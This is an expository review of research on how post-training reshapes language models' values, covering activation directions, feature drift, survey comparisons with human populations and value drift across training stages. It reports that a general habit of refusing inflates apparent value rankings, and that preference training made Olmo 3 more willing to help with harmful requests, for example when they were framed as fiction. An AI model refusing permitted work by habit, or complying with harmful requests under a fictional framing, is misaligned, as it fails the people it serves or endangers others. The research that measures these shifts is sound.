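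All five foundations were separable in all seven base models, with gaps of 0.16 to 0.71 at the best layer. So the structure exists before post-training, but some of it is weak. To count as separable, a foundation only needed its posts to outscore comparison posts in 55% of random pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

Post-training changed this structure differently in each family. In Llama 3.1 8B the separation for care grew by 0.35, and in Mistral 7B the separation for sanctity grew by 0.25. In Qwen 2.5 7B it shrank for all five foundations, by 0.09 to 0.34. Llama 3.1 70B hardly changed. Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training selectively rewires moral structure that pretraining created. The gains are stronger evidence for this than the losses, because each comparison used the layer where the base model had done best. A trained model would tend to look somewhat worse at that layer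 even if its best result had only moved to another one.

They also found that in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, posts about a moral foundation typically scored below the comparison set in 33% of layers, the opposite of what the label implies. In the trained version, this happened in only 4% of layers. At one of the affected layers, subtracting the base model's reading from the trained model's could show a large moral change when only the sign of the scale had changed.

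The other concerns the size of a shift. Yu and colleagues steered models along these directions as the models answered a standard questionnaire about moral foundations. A push of the same relative size moved the answers of Llama 3.1 8B about 3.5 times as much after post-training as before, and those of Mistral 7B about 20 times as much. In the Qwen models, post-training reduced the effect of the push by a factor of two to four. Equal shifts along a shared direction can therefore change what a model says about morality by very different amounts.

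### Existing features, new uses

Trait directions are ones that a researcher went looking for, so they can't reveal whether post-training also created something new. Sparse autoencoders start from the activations instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from just a few of them:

$$\mathbf h \approx \mathbf b + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf h)\, \mathbf d_i$$

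$\mathbf d_i$ is a feature's direction, $f_i(\mathbf h)$ is how strongly the feature is active, and $\mathbf b$ is a constant vector. For most features, $f_i(\mathbf h)$ is zero. If post-training mostly created new concepts, a dictionary learned from the base model should reconstruct the chat model's activations poorly.

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) found that the base model's feature dictionary reconstructs the chat model's activations about as well as the base model's, but that the features are active on different inputs. In a case study of refusal, some of these features had come to respond to harmful instructions in the chat model, and intervening on them confirmed that they help cause refusal. Fine-tuning seems to have built this new behaviour mostly from existing features. The chat model could still have a new direction in the part of its activations that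 the dictionary fails to reconstruct, but it would have to be small.

This is probably the clearest case where the first condition holds but the second is doubtful. The refusal features have the same directions in both models, but a label based on the text that activates them in the base model would miss what they do in the chat model. A higher reading after post-training might mean that the original concept is more strongly present, or that the feature has acquired another function.

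### When a grammar direction tracks morality

A label can also be wrong within a single model. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested this with three kinds of "good": morally good, grammatically good and expensive. They wrote 17 sentences about actions that ranged from donating a kidney to attacking a crowded venue, and made four versions of each, from flawless to badly ungrammatical. People judged morality and grammar separately, and their two sets of ratings for the 68 sentences had a correlation of only 0.05.

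Many models did much worse. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen 2.5 7B gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. It gave 9.29 to a sentence that contained an error but was about paying for clean water in poor villages.

The table shows how closely several grammar scores followed people's ratings. The first two rows are projections onto a grammar direction, and the others are ratings that chat models gave when asked.

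| Source of the grammar score | Correlation with human moral ratings | Correlation with human grammar ratings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large (projection) | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Gemini embedding-001 (projection) | 0.59 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (rating) | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 2 9B (rating) | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 (rating) | 0.07 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (rating) | 0.06 | 0.98 |

The top row is the most striking because a direction named after grammar tracked morality far better than it tracked grammar. But the direction comes from an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers for uses such as search and does not write answers. Cho and colleagues also built it from short phrases, such as "well written" minus "poorly written", rather than from contrasting sentences. The figures of 0.68 and 0.14 are therefore not direct evidence about a chat model's activations.

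Researchers measured activations in chat models with downloadable weights, using contrasting sentences. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the correlation between readings on the moral and grammar directions peaked at 0.75 across layers. At the peak layer, the moral reading responded only to morality, so its label was fairly accurate in this test. The grammar reading responded to morality as well as to grammatical errors, so "grammar" was not an accurate label for it.

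These directions had passed the usual checks. The moral direction tracked human ratings of 464 other scenarios, the grammar direction separated correct sentences from incorrect ones, and none of the directions tracked irrelevant qualities such as the size of animals. The checks missed the problem because none of them varied morality and grammar independently.

Nor is it enough to check that two directions are perpendicular. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations over a set of sentences, the correlation between readings on directions $\mathbf d_1$ and $\mathbf d_2$ is

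$$r = \frac{\mathbf d_1^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf d_2}{\sqrt{(\mathbf d_1^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf d_1)(\mathbf d_2^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf d_2)}}$$

Readings along the perpendicular directions $\mathbf d_1 = (1,0)$ and $\mathbf d_2 = (0,1)$ can still be correlated. For four sentences with activations $(2,2)$, $(-2,-2)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, the readings along each direction have a variance of 2.5 and their covariance is 1.5, so their correlation is 0.6. This is because the two components of the model's activations are correlated across these sentences.

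The entanglement also affects models' behavior. Cho and colleagues reversed the part of Qwen 2.5 7B's activations along the moral direction while the model judged the prices of objects in morally good or bad scenes. The correlation between its ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Removing that part instead of reversing it did not work reliably, and they are not sure why. Asking models to reason step by step before rating grammar removed the significant correlations with morality in all 11 models that had shown them. The recent closed models in the table show almost no such confusion in their grammar ratings, but outside researchers can't check whether it remains in the activations without the models' weights.

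Mistral Small 24B is the worst case for comparisons with a base model. All three models tested showed entanglement in both their base and instruction-tuned versions, but at one layer of Mistral the correlation between moral and grammar readings differed by 1.07 between the two versions. A difference greater than 1 means the correlations had opposite signs, so morally good sentences tended to get higher grammar readings in one version and lower ones in the other. This reversal alone could make the two versions' "grammar" readings differ.

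Grammar is an easy case because anyone can count the errors. Showing that a projection measures only power-seeking would require the same kind of evidence. The test sentences would have to vary power-seeking independently of confidence, rudeness and general harmfulness, people would have to rate the sentences on all four, and the projection would have to track only the power-seeking ratings. Without this evidence, an apparent shift toward power-seeking may just be a shift toward "bad". Cho and colleagues suspect that entangled values also cause emergent misalignment, since training that reverses one kind of good would then reverse others. They have not tested this, but it would be consistent with Nghiem and colleagues' finding that a single axis accounted for most of the drift in their fine-tuning runs.

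### Comparing a position with people

If a direction passes these tests in both the trained model and its base model, researchers can compare the two models' activations along it, using the same prompts and layer. They can then see which way post-training moved the activations and whether later training moved them back. Given the steering results, they should also check how much a given shift changes each model's answers.

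These results still don't provide a human reference point. The average role that defines the Assistant Axis depends on a list of roles that the researchers wrote with Claude Sonnet 4. The list includes a leviathan and a swarm, and a different list would give a different average. Steering a model away from the Assistant can make it sound more human without making its values more typical of humans. When Lu and colleagues steered Qwen this way and prompted it to act as an economist, its output included a claim to have been born in São Paulo.

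The moral directions have a closer link to people, because human annotators labelled the Reddit posts. But the annotators judged what each post was about, not how much they cared about it themselves. Recognizing an appeal to loyalty doesn't require valuing loyalty, so a model whose activations separate posts about loyalty from other posts may give loyalty a lot of weight in its choices or none. To find out whether it gives loyalty about as much weight as people do, researchers have to ask people and the model the same questions.

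## How close are a model's survey answers to those of human populations?

Surveys make this comparison possible because thousands of people have already answered the same questions. A model can differ from a population in its typical answer, in how much its answers vary, or in both. Standard post-training clearly reduces the variation. Its effect on the typical answer is much less consistent, and for many base models it is hard to tell whether there is a typical answer.

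### The main surveys

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls, with the answers of 60 demographic groups in the US. The questions cover topics from abortion to automation. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA for comparisons between countries. Its 2,556 questions come from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey.

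The World Values Survey covers people's views on religion, politics, social norms and the economy. Its seventh wave reached 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). One question is whether employers should put citizens ahead of immigrants when jobs are scarce.

Such questions reveal values only indirectly. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz designed a questionnaire that asks about values themselves. It describes people, and respondents rate how similar each person is to themselves on a scale from 1 to 6. The revised version has 57 descriptions, three for each of 19 values (*Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, 2025). For example, a description of someone who finds it important to have a good time counts toward hedonism.

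Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers subtract each respondent's overall average rating from their average for each value. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) scored 959 Americans this way. If one person averages 5 on hedonism and 4.5 overall, and another averages 3 and 2.5, both score +0.5. The scores therefore measure priorities among the 19 values, and they would not change if a model began to rate every value one point higher.

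### Reading off an answer distribution

Santurkar and colleagues give the model a question with lettered options and look at the probability of each letter as the next token. They ignore all other tokens and rescale the letters' probabilities to sum to one. If the four letters have probabilities of 0.06, 0.12, 0.24 and 0.18, the answer distribution is 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. The researchers leave the option to refuse out of this distribution and count refusals separately.

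When a developer hides a model's answer probabilities, researchers can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that one common measure needs about 100 samples before it is stable. For people, the distribution is the share of respondents who chose each option, sometimes weighted to correct for who took part.

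### Two ways to compare distributions

Let $P$ be people's answer distribution, $Q$ the model's, and $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$ the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats. It stays finite even when the model gives an option no probability, because $M$ gives some probability to every option that either side uses. Durmus and colleagues use its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance.

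The Wasserstein distance, the average shift needed to make one distribution match the other, takes the order of the options into account. With $F$ for the running total of the probabilities, it is

$$W_1(P,Q) = \sum_{k} |F_P(k) - F_Q(k)|$$

A survey might ask whether people agree that men make better business executives than women, with the options "agree strongly" (1), "agree" (2), "disagree" (3) and "disagree strongly" (4). The figures below are invented.

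| Who answers | Distribution | Average | Spread relative to people | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 | 2.9 | 1 | – | – |
| Trained model | 0, 0.1, 0.9, 0 | 2.9 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.196 |
| Base model | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.09 | 0.40 | 0.022 |
| Random choice | 0.25 each | 2.5 | 1.19 | 0.40 | 0.028 |

For the trained model, the running totals after the first three options are 0, 0.1 and 1.0, compared with 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 for people. The gaps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to 0.60. For the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the two distributions, $M$, is (0.05, 0.15, 0.65, 0.15). The KL divergence from $M$ is 0.141 nats for people and 0.252 for the model, and the average is 0.196. The spread is the standard deviation of a set of answers divided by the standard deviation of people's answers.

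Santurkar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance because other measures ignore the order of the answer options. If every person surveyed answered "agree strongly", a model that always answered "agree" and one that always answered "disagree strongly" would have the same Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human answers, but their Wasserstein distances would be 1 and 3.

The trained model in the table matches people's average exactly, but by both measures it is farther from people than the base model is, and farther than a respondent who picks at random. A small distance can therefore mean that a model shares people's views, or only that its answers are spread out.

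### The 2023 results

Santurkar and colleagues surveyed nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They divided each Wasserstein distance by the largest possible one and subtracted the result from 1, so that 1 means a perfect match. By this measure, all 60 demographic groups were closer to the US public as a whole than any of the models was. The base models were most similar to people with lower incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were most similar to people who were liberal, wealthy, well educated and not religious. AI21's tuned model still resembled the base models, so the shift did not occur with every kind of post-training.

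OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained on human feedback, was farther than the base model davinci from every political and income group reported, though the gap was smallest for liberals. Davinci scored 0.774 with liberals and 0.772 with very conservative people, whereas text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 and 0.661.

The main reason was a loss of variety in the model's answers. On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave one option a probability above 0.99. It expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, a higher rate than among real Democrats. Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers had converged on the most common views of liberals and moderates, without the disagreement within those groups.

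Durmus and colleagues surveyed a single Anthropic assistant and found that its answers were closest to those of people in the US, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the assistant gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it. The researchers were surprised that the amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback had no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled.

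They also asked the model how someone from Russia would answer. On sex between unmarried adults, its probability of answering "morally unacceptable" rose from 0.8% to 73.9%, overshooting the share of Russians who gave that answer, which was about 31%.

### How post-training reduces variety

The loss of variety follows fairly directly from the formula for training with a KL penalty. Suppose 55% of raters prefer a response that supports immigration to one that opposes it. A standard reward model turns this majority into a reward gap of $\log(0.55/0.45)$, or 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, as in the earlier example, a model that was evenly split before training would then support immigration 88% of the time.

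The effect is large in recent models. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of base and instruction-tuned models with people's answers to 1,000 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where lower means closer.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
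| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Across seven datasets, the base model was closer to the target distribution than the post-trained model in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama on a task about random draws from an urn. Post-training does not have to make the match worse, as the last column shows. Sorensen and colleagues trained the base models on tasks with many valid answers, such as the opinions of different people, and the resulting models matched unseen datasets about as well as the base models did, or better.

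*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) examined which stage of post-training reduces the variation in a model's answers. Each model read short descriptions of real respondents to the World Values Survey, including their age, country, religion and general outlook, and predicted each person's answers. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers. The ratio was 1.22 for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, so its predictions varied more than the real answers. The ratio fell to 0.59 after supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimization and reinforcement learning changed it only slightly, to 0.64 and then 0.60.

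As the spread halved, accuracy rose only from 50.3% to 51.2%. Always giving each question's most common answer would have scored 52.6%. The base model matched the population's answers most closely of the 16 models tested, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.52, compared with 0.71 after supervised fine-tuning. However, its errors about individual respondents were larger on average. The test used only six questions, and the differences might not be the same on others.

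Training on survey data can worsen this lack of variation. The answers of Ziaei's most accurate model, which was trained on other World Values Survey answers, had half the spread of people's answers overall and only 11% for Nigeria. Sampling from the model's full distribution, instead of always taking its most probable answer, raised the overall ratio only from 0.50 to 0.51. *PLURAL* (2026) similarly reports that training models on particular countries' preferences moved them toward those countries but made the models for different countries more alike.

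Free-text answers also become less varied after instruction tuning. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 general questions and grouped answers with similar wording. Qwen3 14B's base model averaged 9.26 groups per question, while its instruction-tuned version averaged 3.58. Different wording can express the same opinion, so this is weaker evidence about values than the survey results.

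### Lost answers and lost abilities

A model that always gives one answer may still be able to give the others on request. To test this, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on six cultural disagreements, such as individualism versus collectivism, toward one side at a time. With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions before finishing one pass through the training data. The preference carried over to topics outside the training data and to answers in the models' own words.

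With more training, the models also became worse at arguing from the other side when prompted to. In most failures, they could no longer identify which of the two answers expressed the requested view. Few failures were outright refusals to follow the instruction. Some additional training on identifying the right answer restored much of the ability and mostly preserved the models' default preference. The training was deliberately one-sided, so these results show the effect of strong pressure rather than how much ability a typical assistant has lost.

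Milder post-training may leave a model's knowledge of a distribution intact even if the model cannot sample from it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) makes this distinction in its title. It also adds various fractions of the instruction-tuning weight change to a base model, and larger fractions move the model's samples farther from the target distribution. The loss of variety thus seems to be a matter of degree, and undoing part of the weight change can reduce it.

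### Why base models are hard to survey

The advantage of base models in these comparisons calls for some caution, because they often do not answer the question. In tests by Sorensen and colleagues, base models gave only about 50% of their probability to valid options. Rescaling that half produces a tidy distribution but leaves out the probability that went to text that was not an answer. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) also found that base models gave many more invalid responses than instruction-tuned ones, and that their valid responses were less stable. It warns against reading much into those valid responses.

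Even valid answers may depend on the letters labelling the options rather than their meaning. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey. All the models had a substantial bias in how often they chose the option labelled "A", and instruction tuning did not remove it. Depending on the order of the two answers to the question about sex, GPT-2 could appear to represent a mostly female or mostly male population.

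The standard remedy for a model's bias toward certain option labels is to ask each question with the options in every order and average the results. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this, the base models' answers came out close to uniform whatever the question. People split about evenly on whether they are male or female, and most answer "no" when asked if they gave birth in the past year, but the base models' answers to the two questions looked much the same. A model that responds only to labels would produce this result, because if it always picks "A", averaging over all orders gives every option the same probability. Averaging therefore removes the label bias, but the averaged answers may not reflect any opinion.

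Near-uniform answers also distort comparisons between groups. A model that answers almost at random appears to best represent the group whose answers are most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this explained the rankings on several surveys, including ones that earlier studies had used. It may also explain part of the 2023 results. OpenAI's small base model ada scored higher than the much larger davinci with every political group, and it seems unlikely that ada captured these groups' views better.

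This objection does not invalidate the newer results. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B predicted individual answers about as accurately as the models fine-tuned from it, which a model choosing at random could not do. Some of the excess spread in its answers may still be noise. A comparison with a base model should therefore average over different orderings of the answer options, report how much probability went to valid answers, and include the score of a random respondent.

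Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) also question surveys of trained models in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They tested whether a model's cultural alignment stays the same when the test design changes, whether its agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others, and whether prompts can reliably make it represent a culture. They conclude that current survey methods have significant limitations on these points.

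The best counter-evidence comes from Lopez-Sola and colleagues, who reworded all 18 items of their questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. They gave both versions to eight models ten times each. The average scores on the two versions correlated at 0.99 and differed by 0.15 scale points on average. At least for this questionnaire, the exact wording hardly mattered. But rewording an item is a less demanding test than changing the order of its options or the whole format, so both findings can be right.

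### Ten values in 106 models

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of this kind. It gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, each in 625 contexts. It converted the answers into scores from 0 to 1 on ten values from an earlier version of Schwartz's theory: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. It scored about 95,000 human respondents the same way.

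The distance between a model and the average person is the straight-line distance between their ten scores. The average distance among people was 0.527. Ten open models in the main results averaged 0.752. The twelve models listed as closed averaged about 0.95 (Zhang and colleagues give 0.98), ranging from 0.536 for ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 to 1.505 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 was at 0.608. Most of these models were therefore farther from the average person than a typical person is, though some only slightly.

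Zhang and colleagues set up a regression to estimate how a model's size, family and instruction tuning affect each of the ten scores, but they do not print its coefficients. The distances they do report give a rough idea:

- **Size** has no steady effect. GPT-4o was closer to people than GPT-4o mini, at 0.952 against 1.138, but Qwen 2.5 3B was closer than the 7B and 14B versions.
- **Instruction tuning** has no consistent direction. Of 24 pairs of base and tuned models, tuning brought 11 closer to the human average and took 13 farther away.
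- **Family** does not settle the direction either. Nine of the 18 Qwen pairs moved closer, and two of the six Llama pairs did.

The figures for tuning are the least reliable because they come from a two-dimensional map of the ten scores. The map was made with UMAP, which is designed to keep similar profiles near each other but does not preserve distances. Still, the figures provide no evidence that instruction tuning generally moves a model's values toward people's.

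The labels of the ten values are also somewhat doubtful. Five language models voted on which values each survey question measures. For a question about how important friends are in life, all five chose stimulation and conformity. Benevolence, which in Schwartz's theory concerns the welfare of people close to oneself, seems a much better fit. A model that says friends are very important would therefore score higher on conformity. This affects the overall distance less than the individual scores, since human and model answers were converted to scores in the same way. But a claim that a model values conformity more than people do would be hard to trust.

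### The average person and the variety among people

A single distance mixes the typical answer with the spread. If the answers on one scale are roughly normally distributed, a version of the Wasserstein distance separates the two:

$$W_2^2 = (\mu_{\text{model}} - \mu_{\text{people}})^2 + (\sigma_{\text{model}} - \sigma_{\text{people}})^2$$

Here $\mu$ is the average and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. In the invented example about business executives, the trained model's squared distance is 0.41, all of it from the difference in standard deviations. The base model's squared distance is 0.17, nearly all of it from the difference in averages.

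Zhang and colleagues used the ten-dimensional form of this formula and found that differences in the average accounted for about 92% of the squared distance between models and national populations. This does not necessarily contradict the evidence that the main problem is a loss of variety, because their figure covers all ten values at once and compares the spread of a model's scores across question contexts with the spread of scores across different people.

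Whether a lack of spread is a fault depends on what the model is supposed to represent. If it is simulating a population, the spread of its answers matters as much as the average. An assistant answering as itself is more like a single respondent, and a person who took the same survey a hundred times would give nearly the same answers each time without having inhuman values. For an assistant, it therefore makes sense to ask whether its answers fall within the range of people's answers.

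A model could match the distribution of human answers to every question separately and still produce respondents whose answers are too consistent with one another. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* found that models' answers to different questions were more strongly correlated than people's, particularly on cultural identity and national pride.

Confusing the two kinds of difference could easily make a model seem to have recovered when it hasn't. Suppose further training made the trained model in the example choose at random half the time. Its Wasserstein distance from people would fall from 0.60 to 0.20, and it would also be closer to the base model. But its answers would be noisier and its views no more human, and its average answer would drop from 2.9, which matched people's exactly, to 2.7.

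### From survey answers to conduct

Survey answers also don't directly measure how a model behaves. In *Survey-to-Behavior*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing a model's answers changes its behaviour. They had several open models rate descriptions covering 20 human values, then fine-tuned the models to give different ratings. The models' answers to new survey questions changed as intended. Their moral judgements of situations from Reddit posts and their choices in text adventure games also shifted substantially, although the training had included neither.

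This is good evidence that survey answers and behaviour share some disposition that training can move. It does not establish that the survey answers of a model without such training predict its behaviour, which would require comparing many models' answers with their conduct. Dierking and colleagues' experiments give a reason to doubt that they do. Some of their partly trained models no longer chose the opposing side's answer when prompted to, but could still argue for that side in their own words. A multiple-choice survey would not have detected that ability.

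## When in training do a model's expressed values change?

Asking successive checkpoints the same questions can show which stage of post-training changed a model's answers. Most surveys cannot show this because they test only finished models. In the open models tested so far, supervised fine-tuning usually changes expressed values the most, the effect of preference optimization depends heavily on the data, and a final round of reinforcement learning usually changes little. However, part of the measured change reflects only how often the model refuses to answer.

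### Drift magnitude and drift time

Bhatia and colleagues took their questions from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts from people in 75 countries. They grouped the prompts by topic, kept 11 topics on which people disagree, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty, and drew 50 questions from each. Every checkpoint wrote five free-form answers to each of the 550 questions. GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of 25,000 answers.

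Averaging over a topic gives the three-number value $v(T)$ defined at the start, and the drift magnitude of a stance $s$ is the signed change in its score from checkpoint $t$ to a later checkpoint $t'$. The second measure, drift time, is the fraction of the training steps that pass before the stance gets close to its most extreme value:

$$\eta_s(t,t') = \frac{\text{steps until } v(T)_s \text{ is within the 95\% interval of its peak or low point}}{\text{total steps from } t \text{ to } t'}$$

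Drift time and drift magnitude can describe different events. If support for immigration rises from 0.3 to 0.6 in the first tenth of training and then falls back to 0.3, the drift time is about 0.1 but the drift magnitude is zero. Drift time also means little when a stance barely moves, because noise determines where the peak falls.

### Values learned from ordinary instruction data

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3, on each of two popular datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5. Alpaca contains instructions and answers written by an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Developers use both mainly to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach them values.

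Training on WildChat and Alpaca changed the models' values in different ways. WildChat raised the probability that Llama 3 3B took a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, and that probability was near its peak after 9% of the training. The WildChat checkpoints were about 8% of the training apart, so the change may have happened even faster. Alpaca raised the same base model's probability of a neutral stance by only 0.01, but raised its probability of a supportive stance by 0.15.

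The models seem to have learned their stances from the training data. Among the examples related to the 550 questions, 72.3% of those in WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples and found that 62% were refusals and only 38% discussed the issue in a balanced way. Much of the new neutrality on immigration may therefore come from training on GPT-3.5's refusals.

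### When chosen and rejected answers differ in values

Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference optimization to the fine-tuned models, comparing DPO with two other methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method that uses a separate reward model and a KL penalty. SimPO resembles DPO but has no reference model, and its training signal fades once the preferred answer is sufficiently more probable than the rejected one.

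The paper reports "minimal to no value drift" from training on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. This is a bit too strong, because training on UltraFeedback raised support on climate action by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO, compared with 0.38 from supervised fine-tuning. But most of the other changes it reports for UltraFeedback were between 0 and 0.13, so the general pattern holds.

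Their explanation is that the chosen and rejected answers in these datasets mostly take the same stance and differ in tone, length or style. They call the difference in stance the value gap. If both answers to a question about abortion are neutral and the chosen one is better organized, the pair contains almost no information about which stance on abortion is preferred.

To test this, they had a Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained once with the supporting answers preferred and once with the opposing answers preferred. The table shows how much the preferred stance gained in Llama 3 3B after fine-tuning on WildChat.

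| Topic and preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate action, support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action, oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

DPO can clearly overturn the values that supervised fine-tuning instilled, but it is less clear whether the algorithms cause the differences between the columns. Bhatia and colleagues used the settings that earlier work recommends for each method, so DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. That alone could explain much of DPO's lead.

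They also conclude that DPO amplifies a stance the model already leans toward but moves it only partway toward one it rarely takes. In Qwen3 4B, support for immigration rose by 0.56 when training preferred support, while opposition rose by only 0.16 when training preferred opposition. The Llama results in the table don't fit this conclusion, because DPO moved the model about as far in either direction.

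PPO's apparent stability may also depend on the starting model. When that model was trained on Alpaca instead of WildChat, PPO raised opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54 and to immigration by 0.37. These figures may be wrong, because the published results for the Llama and Qwen models trained on Alpaca contain identical drift magnitudes, and at least one set is presumably a copying error.

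### Ranking 265 values in Olmo 3

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* follows one model, Olmo 3 7B Instruct, through every stage of its training, and measures far more values. The test has 43,960 user queries, each forcing an implicit choice between two of 265 values, such as "playfulness & humor" and "mental health sensitivity". For each query, Claude Opus 4 wrote 14 sample responses, seven for each value, ranging from strongly opposed (0) to strongly in favour (6). A judge model used these samples to score Olmo's response on both scales, and the value with the higher score counted as the one Olmo had chosen.

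The researchers then turned the wins and losses into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which also serves to rank chess players. It gives each value a score $s$ so that

$$P(\text{value } i \text{ beats value } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Two values with equal scores each win half the time, and a value that leads by one point wins about 73% of the time. A single ranking describes some models much better than others. In *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, which used the same kind of data, rankings predicted the winner of new comparisons with 88.1% accuracy for xAI's Grok 4 but only 62.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini (guessing would give 50%).

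Olmo 3 7B Instruct went through two rounds of supervised fine-tuning, the first on worked reasoning and the second on ordinary instructions, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning. The ranking changed most during the second round of fine-tuning and during DPO, less during the first round, and least during reinforcement learning.

Safety-related values ranked low in Olmo's base model, mainly because it tends to continue any text, including a harmful request. Fine-tuning on instructions raised values such as "age & developmental appropriateness" and "trauma responsiveness", probably because the data included examples made for safety training. DPO then lowered the safety-related values part of the way back toward the base model's levels, which Olmo's developers had not intended. It also raised other values, such as "luxury" and "goal orientation".

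Other tests found a change in the same direction. According to Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo, the interpretability company Goodfire found that preference training made the model more capable but also more willing to help with harmful requests, for example when the user presented them as fiction. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B gave unsafe answers to harmful requests. On one benchmark, the rate fell from 39.0% in the base model to 3.0% after instruction fine-tuning, rose during DPO, and was 3.9% in the final model. On another, it was 35.4% in the base model, 4.8% after instruction fine-tuning, and 9.8% in the final model.

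These rates also show that the two large shifts in the ranking may have different practical effects. Fine-tuning removed most of the unsafe answers, and later training brought back only a few. A correlation between rankings does not measure this difference, because a slight change in willingness to help can reorder many values that were close together.

### How much of a ranking is refusal

Many of the 265 values rise or fall together, and the Olmo study traced this largely to refusal. For some values, the sample responses that favour the value most are consistently refusals. For instance, a response that gives top priority to intellectual property rights may decline to reproduce a text. A model that refuses often will therefore appear to prioritise intellectual property, child safety and several other values, even if it only has a general habit of refusing.

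They gave each value a refusal score, the share of refusals among the sample responses most favourable to that value, and compared these scores with the value rankings of 12 leading models. The correlation was strongly positive for Claude models and strongly negative for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Much of the apparently detailed difference in character between these models may therefore reflect how readily they refuse.

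The same problem affects the results for Olmo. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a shorter account of the study, Sun, Conmy and Engels used only the preference data to predict how DPO would change Olmo's values. For each pair, they subtracted the model's activations on the rejected response from those on the chosen one, then projected the difference onto each value's direction. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741. But they found that most of the change in values during DPO came from Olmo refusing less, and that their method was probably just detecting this.

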